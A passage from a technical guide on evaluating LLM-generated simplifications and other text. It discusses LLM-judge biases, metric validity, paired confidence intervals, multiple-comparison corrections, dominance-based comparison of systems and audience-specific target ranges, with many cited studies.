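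Using one judge for several metrics can also make their results look alike. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that sharing an LLM judge predicted similar results more strongly than being meant to measure the same concept. If a profile needs two judged criteria, such as tone and clarity, using a different model for each may help, though the models could still have the same biases.

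Calculated metrics can also track the wrong quality. In Cardon and Doğruöz's sentence data, the readability features correlated more strongly with the marks for meaning (up to 0.43) than with those for simplicity. Simplifications with more distinct words tended to get higher marks for meaning, presumably because they had left less out. In the paragraph data, longer outputs got lower marks for meaning (a correlation of −0.43), perhaps because the systems had padded or invented content. Length is therefore a risky stand-in for coverage, since a higher word count would have gone with better marks for meaning in one dataset and worse marks in the other.

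### Changing one quality at a time

Correlations between metrics depend on which texts happen to be in the sample. If the best system writes both the simplest and the most accurate texts, even two perfectly valid metrics will rise together. A more direct test is to edit a text so that only one quality changes, then check which scores move. For the detailed inflation text, the developer could try these edits:

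| Edit | Score that should change | Scores that should barely change |
|---|---|---|
| "raised its main interest rate" becomes "lowered its main interest rate" | Contradictions | Simplicity, language correctness |
| Delete the sentence about two percent a year | Coverage | Contradictions, language correctness |
| "Loans now cost more" becomes "Credit conditions have deteriorated" | Simplicity | Contradictions, language correctness |
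| "Loans now cost more" becomes "Loans now costs more" | Language correctness | Contradictions, coverage |

If a judge's simplicity score drops after the first edit, the judge is probably scoring the text as a whole. The calculated metrics should easily pass the test in that row, since swapping one verb for another doesn't change sentence length.

A score should change when the quality it names changes and stay the same under irrelevant edits. A judge that gave every text 70 would meet only the second requirement. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore rejects the common assumption that reliability is the main limit on the quality of LLM judges. It also warns against relying on agreement with existing labels, because scoring methods that ignored the quality in question still reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025)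 finds that research on LLM judges has mostly checked whether they agree with other scores and look plausible, and has paid little attention to whether they measure the intended quality.

Edits can also reveal which qualities a judge rewards without being instructed to. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a chat model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with another model's. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13 percent, compressing the answers lowered it by 63 percent, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96 percent. GPT-4o-mini is now an old judge, but a developer would want to know about such a bias before using any judge on simplifications, where a short text is often the goal and a reversed fact is one of the worst errors.

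In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of LLM judges and reward models (models trained on human votes to score answers) with people's. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. They had a language model rewrite the plain version too, so that traces of rewriting wouldn't give the edited answer away. Three people voted on each pair.

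The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4 percent of cases. LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models disagreed with people most on jargon and vagueness, where they differed in more than half of the pairs. A bias toward jargon would be especially harmful in evaluating text simplification, because removing jargon is a large part of that task.

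Part of this seems to come from human votes. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used list formatting, people chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent for jargon. A mild human preference for jargon, or for something that came with it, may have become a strong one in the models. Retraining the reward models on pairs that penalized the five features reduced the disagreement only to 32.5 percent.

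A developer can use these pairs to check a profile with little effort. A hundred edited pairs with three votes each require only 300 judgments per feature, and the developer can reuse them whenever the judge changes.

### When metrics and raters disagree

All of this treats people's judgments as a standard, even though raters have biases too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides an unusually good case for deciding whether the metric or the raters are wrong when they disagree. It reanalyses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first reported how much they cared about seven qualities of AI responses, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. After each conversation, they also judged how well their favourite response did on each quality.

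Chen and colleagues built one text measure for each quality and checked whether it tracked those judgments. The table shows five of the seven measures. An association of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no association.

| Quality in the survey | Text measure | Association with people's perception |
|---|---|---|
| Well written and coherent | Few defects, such as cut-off text or repetition | 0.09 |
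| Covers several viewpoints | Phrases that introduce viewpoints | 0.08 |
| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | 0.01 |
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity in meaning to the request | 0.01 |
| Safe | Phrases that express caution | −0.01 |

Only the coherence and viewpoints metrics were clearly linked to the perceptions they were supposed to capture, and both links were weak. Response length, which the survey never mentioned, was linked to perceived factuality as strongly (0.09) as the coherence metric was to perceived coherence. Length also had the largest weight in the overall ratings. When the other features were equal, a response one standard deviation longer than the others to the same request got 5.56 more points. Similarity to the request added 3.69 points, and phrases of caution added almost nothing.

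People who said they cared about a quality gave no extra weight to its text measure, in large part because the measures are poor. Counting numbers and capital letters is a crude way to measure whether a response is factual, since a false date counts as much as a true one. The Profiler's named-entity ratio has a similar weakness. A developer who saw only these text measures might conclude instead that people don't know what they want.

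But the same people did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. The effect vanished when Chen and colleagues matched people's priorities with the wrong qualities, so it wasn't just that everyone liked the better models. People also seemed to know something about their taste in length, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. Their stated priorities evidently meant something that the text measures did not capture.

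The participants may have shown a halo effect too, since their perceptions of the seven qualities had an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. They may also have taken length as a sign of factual content, much as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more errors in assertive text. But a longer response often does contain more information, and someone who wants information is right to prefer it.

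The data can't show this either way, because nobody independently checked whether the responses were factual. The text measures could also look worse than they are, because people judged the individual qualities only for the response they had liked best, which leaves less variation to explain, and because averages over many participants are less noisy than a measure of a single response. Still, a metric for factual content with an association of 0.01 would be hard to defend.

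The missing check is feasible for a simplification profile. Two or three careful annotators could compare a sample of outputs with their sources and list every contradiction, omission and unsupported statement, without seeing the metric scores or the ratings. If the content metric matched their lists better than ordinary raters did, the developer should trust the metric for accuracy. If the raters matched the lists better, the metric would need repair. If both missed the same errors, as could happen with a long, fluent text that reverses one fact, their agreement would not be evidence that the metric measures accuracy.

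## Using a profile to compare versions and choose among them

A developer who has reason to trust the metrics can use them to decide whether to adopt each new version of a system. Klöser and colleagues designed the Profiler for this purpose, and their own prompts show a common trade-off. Naming a target audience improved readability but reduced coverage, while asking the model to preserve content had the opposite effect. Measurement can establish how large such changes are and whether chance could explain them, but not whether the gain is worth the loss.

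### One development cycle

Suppose the developer adds a line to the prompt asking for shorter sentences and more common words, to raise readability without losing content. Before generating any text, the developer writes down that the change succeeds if readability rises, coverage falls by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and contradictions do not become more common. Without criteria set in advance, the developer may be tempted to judge the change by whichever metric happened to improve.

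The old and new prompts then simplify the same 200 source texts. For each source text, the developer subtracts the old score from the new one. The 95 percent interval for the average change is

mean difference ± 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of source texts. The quantity s / √n is the standard error.

The subtraction removes much of the variation between easy and difficult source texts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the size of the benefit:

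SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

Here SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two versions' averages, and r is the correlation between their scores on the same source texts. If each version had its own source texts, the last term would be zero. In the example below, scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 under both prompts, and r is 0.6.

| Metric | Source texts | Average change | 95% interval |
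|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Same for both versions | +0.03 | +0.005 to +0.055 |
| Readability | Different for each version | +0.03 | −0.009 to +0.069 |
| Coverage | Same for both versions | −0.01 | −0.035 to +0.015 |

Readability has probably improved, which the developer could not have concluded from separate source texts. The change in coverage is still uncertain, because the interval includes both zero and a loss of 0.035, which is more than the developer was willing to accept. It would therefore be careless to report that the new prompt caused "no significant loss".

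The developer could have predicted this. To have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a loss of 0.03, the test needs about 280 source texts if coverage hasn't really changed, and about 630 if the new prompt really lowers it by 0.01. Running both prompts on 650 new source texts would take little work, since nobody has to read them all. If the average changes stayed the same, the coverage interval would run from −0.024 to +0.004, and the prompt would pass. The new texts should form a separate test, because adding a few at a time and stopping as soon as the interval looks right would make a false pass more likely.

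| Readability interval | Coverage interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 0 | Entirely above −0.03 | Keep, unless reading the outputs reveals new faults |
| Entirely above 0 | Includes −0.03 | Test on more source texts |
| Entirely above 0 | Entirely below −0.03 | Revise the prompt |
| Includes 0 or lies below it | Any | Reject, or test further if a worthwhile gain is still possible |

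### Noise that the simple formula misses

A language model usually writes a different text each time it gets the same request, so some of the variation in scores doesn't come from the source texts. The developer can reduce this part by generating several outputs per source text and averaging their scores. In Miller's example, which uses right-or-wrong questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on a programming test with 164 problems, averaging repeated answers reduced the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 percentage points to 1 or 2.

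Miller advises against removing this noise by turning down the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a lower temperature, the developer would be testing a system that behaves differently from the one people will use, and the scores can vary more from question to question than before.

Source texts from the same article resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated texts. When Miller accounted for questions sharing a passage in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. A developer who takes ten excerpts from each article should make the same adjustment, or average the differences within each article before calculating the interval.

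Running the same prompt twice is a useful check on the whole procedure. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes the same check, and the method it adapts also used deliberate changes that the procedure should detect.

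### Reading the largest shifts

Averages don't show how individual texts changed, so the developer should sort the source texts by how much each score changed and read the extremes. Reading the ten texts with the largest loss of coverage, the ten with the largest gain in readability and ten chosen at random would take perhaps an hour. The random ones help because the extremes can give an exaggerated picture of a typical output.

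Reading the simplifications might show that the new prompt removes nearly every number, including the half percentage point in the inflation story. Adding a line to the prompt that tells the model to keep amounts and dates could fix that. Or the facts counted as lost may all be present in the simplifications, in which case the metric needs correcting instead of the prompt.

The best reason to read the texts is to find rare errors. Suppose four of the 200 texts contradict the source under the new prompt only, and none do so under the old prompt only. If the prompts were equally prone to contradictions, a split this uneven would still occur one time in eight, so the difference is not statistically significant. But if all four texts reverse the direction of a change in prices or interest rates, the developer has still found a pattern that needs fixing.

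### False alarms among 23 metrics

The Profiler calculates 23 features. If a new prompt changed none of them and the developer tested each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95²³ ≈ 0.69

On average, slightly more than one feature would appear to have changed. This calculation assumes that the features are independent, but many of the Profiler's features, such as readability and sentence length, overlap. The true chance is therefore probably lower, but still far above 5 percent.

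The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Each feature would then need a p-value below 0.05 / 23, or about 0.0022. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions were really the same. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent even when the features overlap, but it makes real changes much harder to detect. The readability gain in the 200-text example has a p-value of about 0.018, so it would pass as a single planned test but fail as one of 23.

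Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With three p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the smallest is significant under Bonferroni's fixed threshold of 0.0167, but all three are significant under Holm's thresholds of 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05.

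A better solution is to give the 23 features different roles. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify does this when it tests product changes. A success metric has to improve, and a guardrail metric must not get worse by more than a margin set in advance. In the simplification example, readability is the success metric and coverage is a guardrail.

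If success on any one of several metrics is enough to approve a change, each extra metric adds another chance of a false success, so those tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. Guardrail tests need no such correction against false approval, because the new version has to pass all of them. A version with an unacceptable loss of coverage can be approved only if the coverage test wrongly passes it, and adding more guardrails can't make that more likely.

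Guardrails do make it harder for a good version to pass. Suppose the developer has one success metric and three guardrails, and a good prompt has an 80 percent chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, the prompt passes all four only 41 percent of the time. Raising each chance to 95 percent ensures that a good prompt passes all four at least 80 percent of the time, but requires about 65 percent more source texts. That is a small burden for a profile, but it would be a large one for a preference study.

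Schultzberg and colleagues also include checks on the experiment itself. A developer working on text simplification should check that both versions produced a complete text for every source. If the new prompt made the model refuse 15 difficult source texts and the developer dropped them, the remaining texts would make the new prompt look better than it was.

If one of the other features changes, the developer can treat the change as a lead and test it again on new source texts. With 23 independent features and no real changes, the chance that any of them shows a false positive in the same direction both times is about 3 percent. Software can handle most of this arithmetic. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that chooses the tests and combines the results across metrics and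 datasets.

### How much screening saves

A developer with many candidates can use the profile to decide which ones people should judge. The Profiler experiment had 18 configurations, which form 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs. Detecting a 55 percent preference takes 783 votes per pair, so comparing all the pairs separately would take about 119,800 votes. If the developer first uses the profile to narrow the field to three configurations, only three pairs remain, and they need about 2,350 votes.

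This comparison overstates the profile's advantage, because the pairs don't have to be analysed separately. A Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, so votes on A against C and on B against C also help to compare A with B. If k configurations are about equally good and every pair gets the same number of votes, the pooled fit needs roughly (k − 1) × 783 votes in total to compare each pair as precisely as a separate study would.

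| Configurations | Votes, pairs tested separately | Votes, pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 119,799 | 13,311 |
| 3 | 2,349 | 1,566 |

Screening still saves 88 percent of the votes, provided that the preferences fit a single scale. But it matters more whether the three remaining versions include the one people would have chosen. A screen unrelated to people's preferences would keep that version only one time in six. The developer would then save nearly 12,000 votes but usually ship the wrong configuration, even after a careful human study of the remaining three.

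An older study relevant to this risk, *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis* (Ni'mah, Fang and colleagues, 2023), proposed a "metric preference checklist" that tests separately whether a metric can tell systems apart and whether it ranks them as people do. It measured how well scores separate two systems with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the shares of each system's outputs that score below that threshold. Zero means the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and 1 means they don't overlap.

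On one set of summaries, human ratings separated the closest systems by 0.145, while UniEval, a metric trained to score several qualities, separated them by 0.269. Ni'mah and colleagues conclude that metrics can be more discriminating than people. But they had picked these systems because their average human ratings were close, which partly explains the low human figure. The larger gap in UniEval's scores may reflect a real difference that raters missed, or one that didn't matter to them.

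In their other results, perplexity was the best metric at separating low-quality from high-quality outputs in one dataset, but it did not rank them as people did. BERTScore separated some systems poorly, but its ranking was closer to people's. Before screening with a metric, a developer should therefore check how it ranks earlier versions that people have already compared.

It also seems wise to use the screen mainly to remove configurations with clear faults, such as frequent contradictions, and not to separate candidates whose scores are nearly equal. The developer can use the pooled fit to check the screen. The 2,349 votes that three separate comparisons would need are enough for a pooled comparison of four configurations, so the fourth can be one chosen at random from those the screen rejected. If readers prefer it to the configurations that passed, the screen is probably removing good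 versions.

### How much each quality counts

Suppose two configurations remain. A scores 0.80 on readability and 0.50 on coverage, and B scores 0.60 and 0.75. A weighted average turns each profile into a single number:

| Weight on readability / coverage | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.710 | 0.645 | A |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.675 | B |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.590 | 0.705 | B |

A wins whenever readability has more than about 56 percent of the weight. Neither the profile nor further measurement of A and B can determine how much weight readability should have.

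The effect of equal weights depends on how the metrics are scaled, so they aren't neutral. If the steepness setting of the Profiler's readability score pushes both versions close to 1.00, readability has almost no influence on the choice, whatever weight the developer gives it.

Schultzberg and colleagues note that companies sometimes combine their metrics into one criterion. They warn that designing one takes prolonged research and broad agreement within the company, and that people may struggle to understand a result that mixes many outcomes.

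Developers can also fit the weights to human ratings. Q*Text, the combined score that Garces Arias and colleagues built for open-ended text, shows what this can lead to. It rescales diversity, coherence and perplexity to run from 0 to 1, with perplexity reversed so that predictable text scores high, and then calculates

Q*Text = Σ wᵢ Mᵢ exp(−αᵢ (Mᵢ − μᵢ)²) / Σ wᵢ

For each metric, M is the rescaled value, w is the weight and μ is a target. The exponential term reduces the contribution of values far from the target, and α controls how quickly it does so. A computer search produced these values:

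| Metric | Weight w | Share of total weight | Target μ | Penalty strength α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 3.853 | 73% | 0.854 | 7.370 |
| Coherence | 0.834 | 16% | 0.000 | 1.496 |
| Perplexity, reversed | 0.586 | 11% | 0.458 | 2.579 |

The fitted score has a rank correlation of 0.55 with the ratings used to fit it. Some of the fitted values are hard to defend as a description of good writing. Because the target for coherence is zero, extra coherence raises the score only until M reaches about 0.58, then lowers it. The most coherent text in the data therefore gains less from its coherence than a text slightly above the middle of the range. The heavy weight on diversity would also be a poor choice for simplification.

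With the printed values, the formula gives at most about 0.77, but Garces Arias and colleagues report scores as high as 87. They must have rescaled the results further or used different values, so anyone who wants to reproduce the scores should check the code.

How metrics are combined can matter as much as which metrics are used. Across 5,261 prompts, one configuration of the model Falcon 2 received the highest score on Q*Text, which combines three metrics, more often than any other configuration, on 21 percent of the prompts. Garces Arias and colleagues also counted how often each configuration beat another on the same three metrics and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the counts. In the resulting ranking, the Falcon 2 configuration came in the bottom 50 of 354.

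### Dominance as a way to avoid weights

One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. It then scores higher overall under any positive weights, so the developer can discard the other version without deciding which metrics matter most. In the example, neither A nor B dominates the other, because each is ahead on one metric.

One version rarely dominates another when the profile is long. If two versions differ on every metric and each metric is equally likely to favour either version, independently of the others, the probability that one dominates is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, where m is the number of metrics. That is 25 percent for three metrics and 0.4 percent for the Profiler's nine. Real metrics overlap, which makes dominance somewhat more likely than this, but a developer who adds metrics to be thorough also makes a clear winner less likely.

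Generalized stochastic dominance is a more flexible version of the idea. Researchers had already used it to compare classification algorithms, for example in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022). *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* adapts it to writing. The method compares whole collections of outputs in six steps:

1. Give every output a list of scores, and decide what each score means. For a cardinal score, the size of a difference is meaningful. For an ordinal score, such as a rating from 1 to 5, only the order is.
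2. Treat one list as at least as good as another if none of its scores is lower.
3. Compare improvements where possible. One improvement is at least as large as another if it is at least as large on every cardinal score and, on every ordinal score, starts no higher and ends no lower. Moving from a rating of 2 to 5 is thus a larger improvement than moving from 3 to 4, but the method can't compare a move from 1 to 2 with a move from 4 to 5.
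4. Consider every utility function that respects these comparisons. A utility function turns a list of scores into a single value, so each one is a possible view of how much the qualities count.
5. Declare that system A dominates system B if A's average value is at least as high as B's under every one of these functions.
6. Remove every system that another one strictly dominates. The systems that remain form the undominated set.

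In symbols, step 5 requires E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every permitted utility function u, where E is the average over prompts.

Comparing two systems' ratings as groups can give a different result from comparing their texts prompt by prompt. Suppose system A receives ordinal ratings of 5 and 3 on two prompts, and system B receives 3 and 4. B wins the second prompt, but A dominates when the ratings are sorted, with 3 and 5 against B's 3 and 4. Any utility function that prefers higher ratings gives A at least as high an average. If B had received 4 and 4 instead, the systems would be incomparable, because the result would depend on whether the step from 4 to 5 is worth more than the step from 3 to 4, which ordinal ratings don't measure.

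### Human writing against five decoding strategies

The 2025 experiment in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* asked whether any automatic method had made human writing redundant. The model Qwen 2.5 7B continued 50 openings from Wikipedia and Wikinews with five decoding strategies, which are rules for choosing the next word from the model's probabilities:

- beam search, which keeps several promising continuations and looks for the most probable one
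- contrastive search, which balances probability against repetition
- temperature sampling, which draws words at random after adjusting how strongly the likely ones are favoured
- top-k sampling, which draws from a fixed number of the most probable words
- top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest group of words whose combined probability exceeds a threshold

Each opening had six texts, including the original human continuation, for 300 in all. Each text had a Q*Text score, treated as cardinal, and ordinal ratings from 1 to 5 by two of the paper's authors, who did not know its source.

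The null hypothesis was that human writing lies outside the undominated set. Rejecting it required a significant result in all five comparisons between human writing and a decoding strategy. As with guardrails, no correction for false approval is needed when every test must succeed. For each comparison, the researchers found the utility function least favourable to human writing and used resampling to judge whether the outcome could be due to chance. All five results were significant at the 5 percent level, so they concluded that human writing belongs to the undominated set.

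This result is weaker than a win for human writing, because a system can stay in the undominated set by being best under a single permitted utility function, even if it does badly under most others. The conclusion is also fragile, since it holds if one of the 50 prompts comes from a different population than the method assumes, but not if two do. Qwen 2.5 7B is a small, old model, so the experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about current systems.

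The two raters agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.324, although 83 percent of their ratings were within one point of each other. A more awkward problem is that the method was meant to avoid arbitrary weights, but one of its three criteria was Q*Text, a score that contains three fitted weights and six other fitted values. Using diversity, coherence and perplexity as separate criteria would have fit that aim better, but it would have made it even harder for any system to dominate another.

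### What incomparable systems leave undecided

Calling two versions incomparable doesn't mean they are equally good. If A and B had the same profile, the developer could choose the cheaper one. But when A is more readable and B has better coverage, the choice affects what readers get. Testing on more source texts will narrow the intervals around these leads, but it won't make either lead disappear.

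The methods for handling incomparability can be hard to interpret. Garces Arias and colleagues examined four configurations of the model Mistral 3 that had led a Bradley-Terry ranking. For each of 1,314 prompts, they recorded which configurations dominated which, then used a measure called union-free generic depth to find the most central pattern. This was the pattern in which no configuration dominated any other, but it occurred on only one prompt, while the pattern with the lowest depth occurred on 646. A pattern has high depth when it lies between the others, even if it is rare. A developer who wants to know how often one version beats another would learn more from the counts.

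Setting a minimum is often easier than choosing weights. If coverage must be at least 0.60, only B qualifies. If 0.45 is enough, both qualify and the developer can choose A for its readability. Choosing the minimum still requires a judgment about readers' needs, but people who know the readers can discuss it in concrete terms. Someone with a mortgage may need to know that interest rates rose by half a percentage point, while someone who only wants to follow the news may not. The developer may not have to choose a single version, because B suits the reader with the mortgage and A suits the one following the news.

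## Evaluating a system that writes for several audiences

When a system writes a concise and a detailed version of the same news item, its developer has to find out whether each version suits its intended readers. Suppose 100 people with mortgages and 100 casual news readers compare two such texts about interest rates. If 70 of the mortgage holders choose the detailed text and 70 of the casual readers choose the concise one, each text gets 100 votes in total. Pooling the votes makes the texts look equally good, although each audience clearly prefers one of them.

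### What pooled votes hide

Pooling can hide disagreement even when the total isn't a tie. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary populations whose members rank six models, A to F.

| Population | Share of users | Rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 60% | ABCDEF |
| Split | 40% | FEDCBA |
| Mixed | 10% each | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

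For any two models, 60 percent of people in each population prefer the one with the earlier letter. A Bradley-Terry model uses only these pairwise results, so it ranks the models from A to F in both cases.

Suppose each user tries the top three models. In the mixed population, everyone finds their favourite, which is A for 50 percent, B for 30 percent and C for 20 percent. In the split population, 40 percent of users try only the three models they like least.

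More votes of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the two populations. An analyst might notice that the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, because it predicts that if each model beats the next one 60 percent of the time, A will beat F 88 percent of the time, when the actual figure is 60. But the fit is equally bad for both populations. They differ in how each person's votes are correlated. In the split population, everyone who prefers B to A also prefers F to E, while in the mixed population only a quarter of those who prefer B to A do. A study that doesn't record who cast each vote loses this information.

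### Protecting a large minority

To prevent the failure in the split population, Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a rule called local stability from research on electing committees. A list of k models is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same excluded model to every model on the list. In the split population, 40 percent of users prefer F to A, B and C. The limit for a list of three is 33 percent, so the list is not stable. Replacing C with F makes it stable, because every user's favourite is then on the list.

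A ranking has to pass this test at every length. The proposed method builds the ranking in rounds. It picks models that suit many users, sets those users aside, and picks the next models for the remaining users.

In a simulation with 20 leading models from LMArena, the Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes broke the rule for the top four or five places, but the new rankings never did. The simulated users were clustered around types of prompt, such as the largest topics on the site, so the result doesn't show how real people's preferences divide. The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulation results. For a full ranking, it allows at least 64/k of users to prefer a model outside the top k, so it rules out nothing when k is 64 or less.

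The rule is of limited use to a developer of simplification systems. If the developer ships only one version, k is 1 and the limit is 100 percent, so any choice satisfies it. With five versions, the rule still doesn't protect a group that makes up less than a fifth of users, and protecting a group of 5 percent would require at least 21 versions. Readers with intellectual disabilities could easily be that small a share of a news site's visitors. The method also assumes that people choose consistently, but the readers in the study by Gao and colleagues often didn't.

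Local stability makes the most sense when nobody knows which groups exist. A developer who already knows that a text is for language learners can count the learners' votes separately.

### How much groups disagree about chat models

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes HUMAINE, an evaluation in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 chat models. The researchers recruited 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and calculated how far each model's rank in a group was from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

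The ranking covers models that newer ones have since replaced, including the winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pattern of disagreement may outlast the ranking, but the size of the disagreement is uncertain. On average, each model took part in only about 130 to 190 comparisons per group, so chance must have moved some closely matched models by a place or two. But groups of all three kinds had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the shift was so much larger for age.

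Age may not be the direct cause. Participants chose their own topics, and younger and older people probably asked about different things. Since model rankings depend on the type of prompt, two age groups could produce different rankings even if they had the same taste. A simplification study can avoid this problem by giving every audience the same source texts.

The authors all work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. Prolific gains commercially if developers conclude they need balanced samples of people. The authors have released the data, so others can check the analysis.

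Participants in the study also found some questions much harder to answer than others. They declared a tie in 65 percent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10 percent when they chose an overall winner. About 72 percent of the conversations were requests for information, which may have given participants little evidence about safety. At these tie rates, a developer who needs 783 decisive votes would have to collect about 2,240 votes on trust, ethics and safety, but only 870 on overall preference. Asking every audience about every quality would therefore require a large number of votes.

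### Setting a target range for each audience

A diagnostic profile offers a cheaper way to handle several audiences. The developer sets a target range for each metric and audience, then checks whether the outputs fall within it. For the inflation example, the ranges might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Metric | News readers | Mortgage holders | Concise text | Detailed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
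| Words per sentence | At most 10 | At most 12 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Facts kept, out of 6 | At least 2 | At least 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Length relative to source | At most 0.8 | At most 2 | 0.33 | 1.53 |
| Contradictions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The concise text meets every target for news readers but leaves out too much for mortgage holders. The detailed text meets every target for mortgage holders but is too long for news readers. The faulty text fails for both audiences because accuracy is a universal quality whose target shouldn't vary. The developer measures each text only once and can compare the results with the target ranges for any number of audiences.

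Reporting the share of texts within each target range is better than checking only the average. An average of 10 words per sentence could come from half the texts averaging 5 and the other half 15. The developer should also count how many texts meet all the target ranges at once, which can be far fewer than meet any single one.

The right score on a metric can be high for one audience and low for another. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains a computer's prediction of diabetes or stroke risk to patients, clinicians and data scientists. One metric checks whether an explanation correctly reports measurements such as blood glucose. Explanations for clinicians scored 0.998 or higher, while those for patients scored 0, as intended, because the system leaves raw numbers out of them. Averaging the scores across all three audiences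 would make this deliberate omission look like a fault.

Two other metrics suggest that the patients' version still needs work. Its average reading level was grade 12, the end of secondary school in the United States. That is easier than the clinicians' version, at grade 17, but well above a target of, say, grade 6 to 8.

The second problem concerns a universal quality, whether the explanation shows which factors raised the predicted risk and which lowered it. According to a language model that extracted these directions, the versions for clinicians and data scientists were right every time, but the patients' version scored only 0.698. A simpler system that only named the audience in its prompt scored 0.99 for patients. Musicco and colleagues don't separate missing directions, which make the text vague, from reversed ones, which make it false.

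### Does the text change for the right readers?

Naming an audience in the prompt usually changes the output, but the change may not help that audience specifically. *X+Slides* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on slide decks that AI systems made from papers and reports on 113 topics. A language model wrote 8,133 questions answerable from the sources. Another model then gave each question a separate weight between 0 and 1 for specialists, learners and decision makers, based on how much each audience needed the answer.

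For a given audience, the score includes only questions with a weight of at least 0.7:

coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here w is the question's weight, and c is 1 if the slides answer the question correctly and 0 otherwise. In the inflation example, a mortgage holder might need to know whether rates rose, by how much, and what happens to loans. If each question has a weight of 1, the concise text scores 0.33 because it answers only the first. The same text scores 1 for a news reader who needs only that answer.

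The score separates what a text contains from what an audience needs, so the developer can add a new audience by assigning new weights to the existing questions. Naming the audience in the prompt raised coverage for both main systems:

| Audience | DeepPresenter | SlideTailor |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | +0.083 | +0.074 |
| Learners | +0.056 | +0.101 |
| Decision makers | +0.032 | +0.071 |

Only DeepPresenter's gain for decision makers could plausibly be due to chance. A third system, NotebookLM, did worse for learners and decision makers when the prompt named those audiences, though Chen and colleagues tested it on only 20 topics.

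Higher coverage could just mean that the slides contain more information of every kind. In a separate test on 20 topics, deleting the description of the occasion from DeepPresenter's prompt raised coverage by 0.24 to 0.38, a much bigger effect than naming the audience had. The slides also became less accurate. To check for real adaptation, the developer has to score the slides made for each audience against the needs of all the audiences:

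| Prompt named | Coverage for specialists | Coverage for learners | Coverage for decision makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.639 |
| Learners | 0.543 | 0.685 | 0.669 |
| Decision makers | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.637 |

Chen and colleagues compare the scores within each row and conclude that the prompts for learners and decision makers reached their intended audiences, while the one for specialists did not. But specialists' questions were harder to cover under every prompt, so this comparison can't distinguish a difficult audience from a badly aimed text. Comparing scores within each column is more informative, because it shows which prompt served each audience best. The learner prompt scored highest for all three audiences, so a developer who wanted slides for decision makers would have got slightly better coverage by requesting slides for learners.

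The differences within the columns are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. Still, the results provide little evidence that each audience got the slides that suited it best.

A model assigned the weights using the same audience descriptions that appeared in the slide prompts, and no specialists, learners or decision makers checked the weights. High coverage therefore means that the slides match a language model's estimate of what the audience needs.

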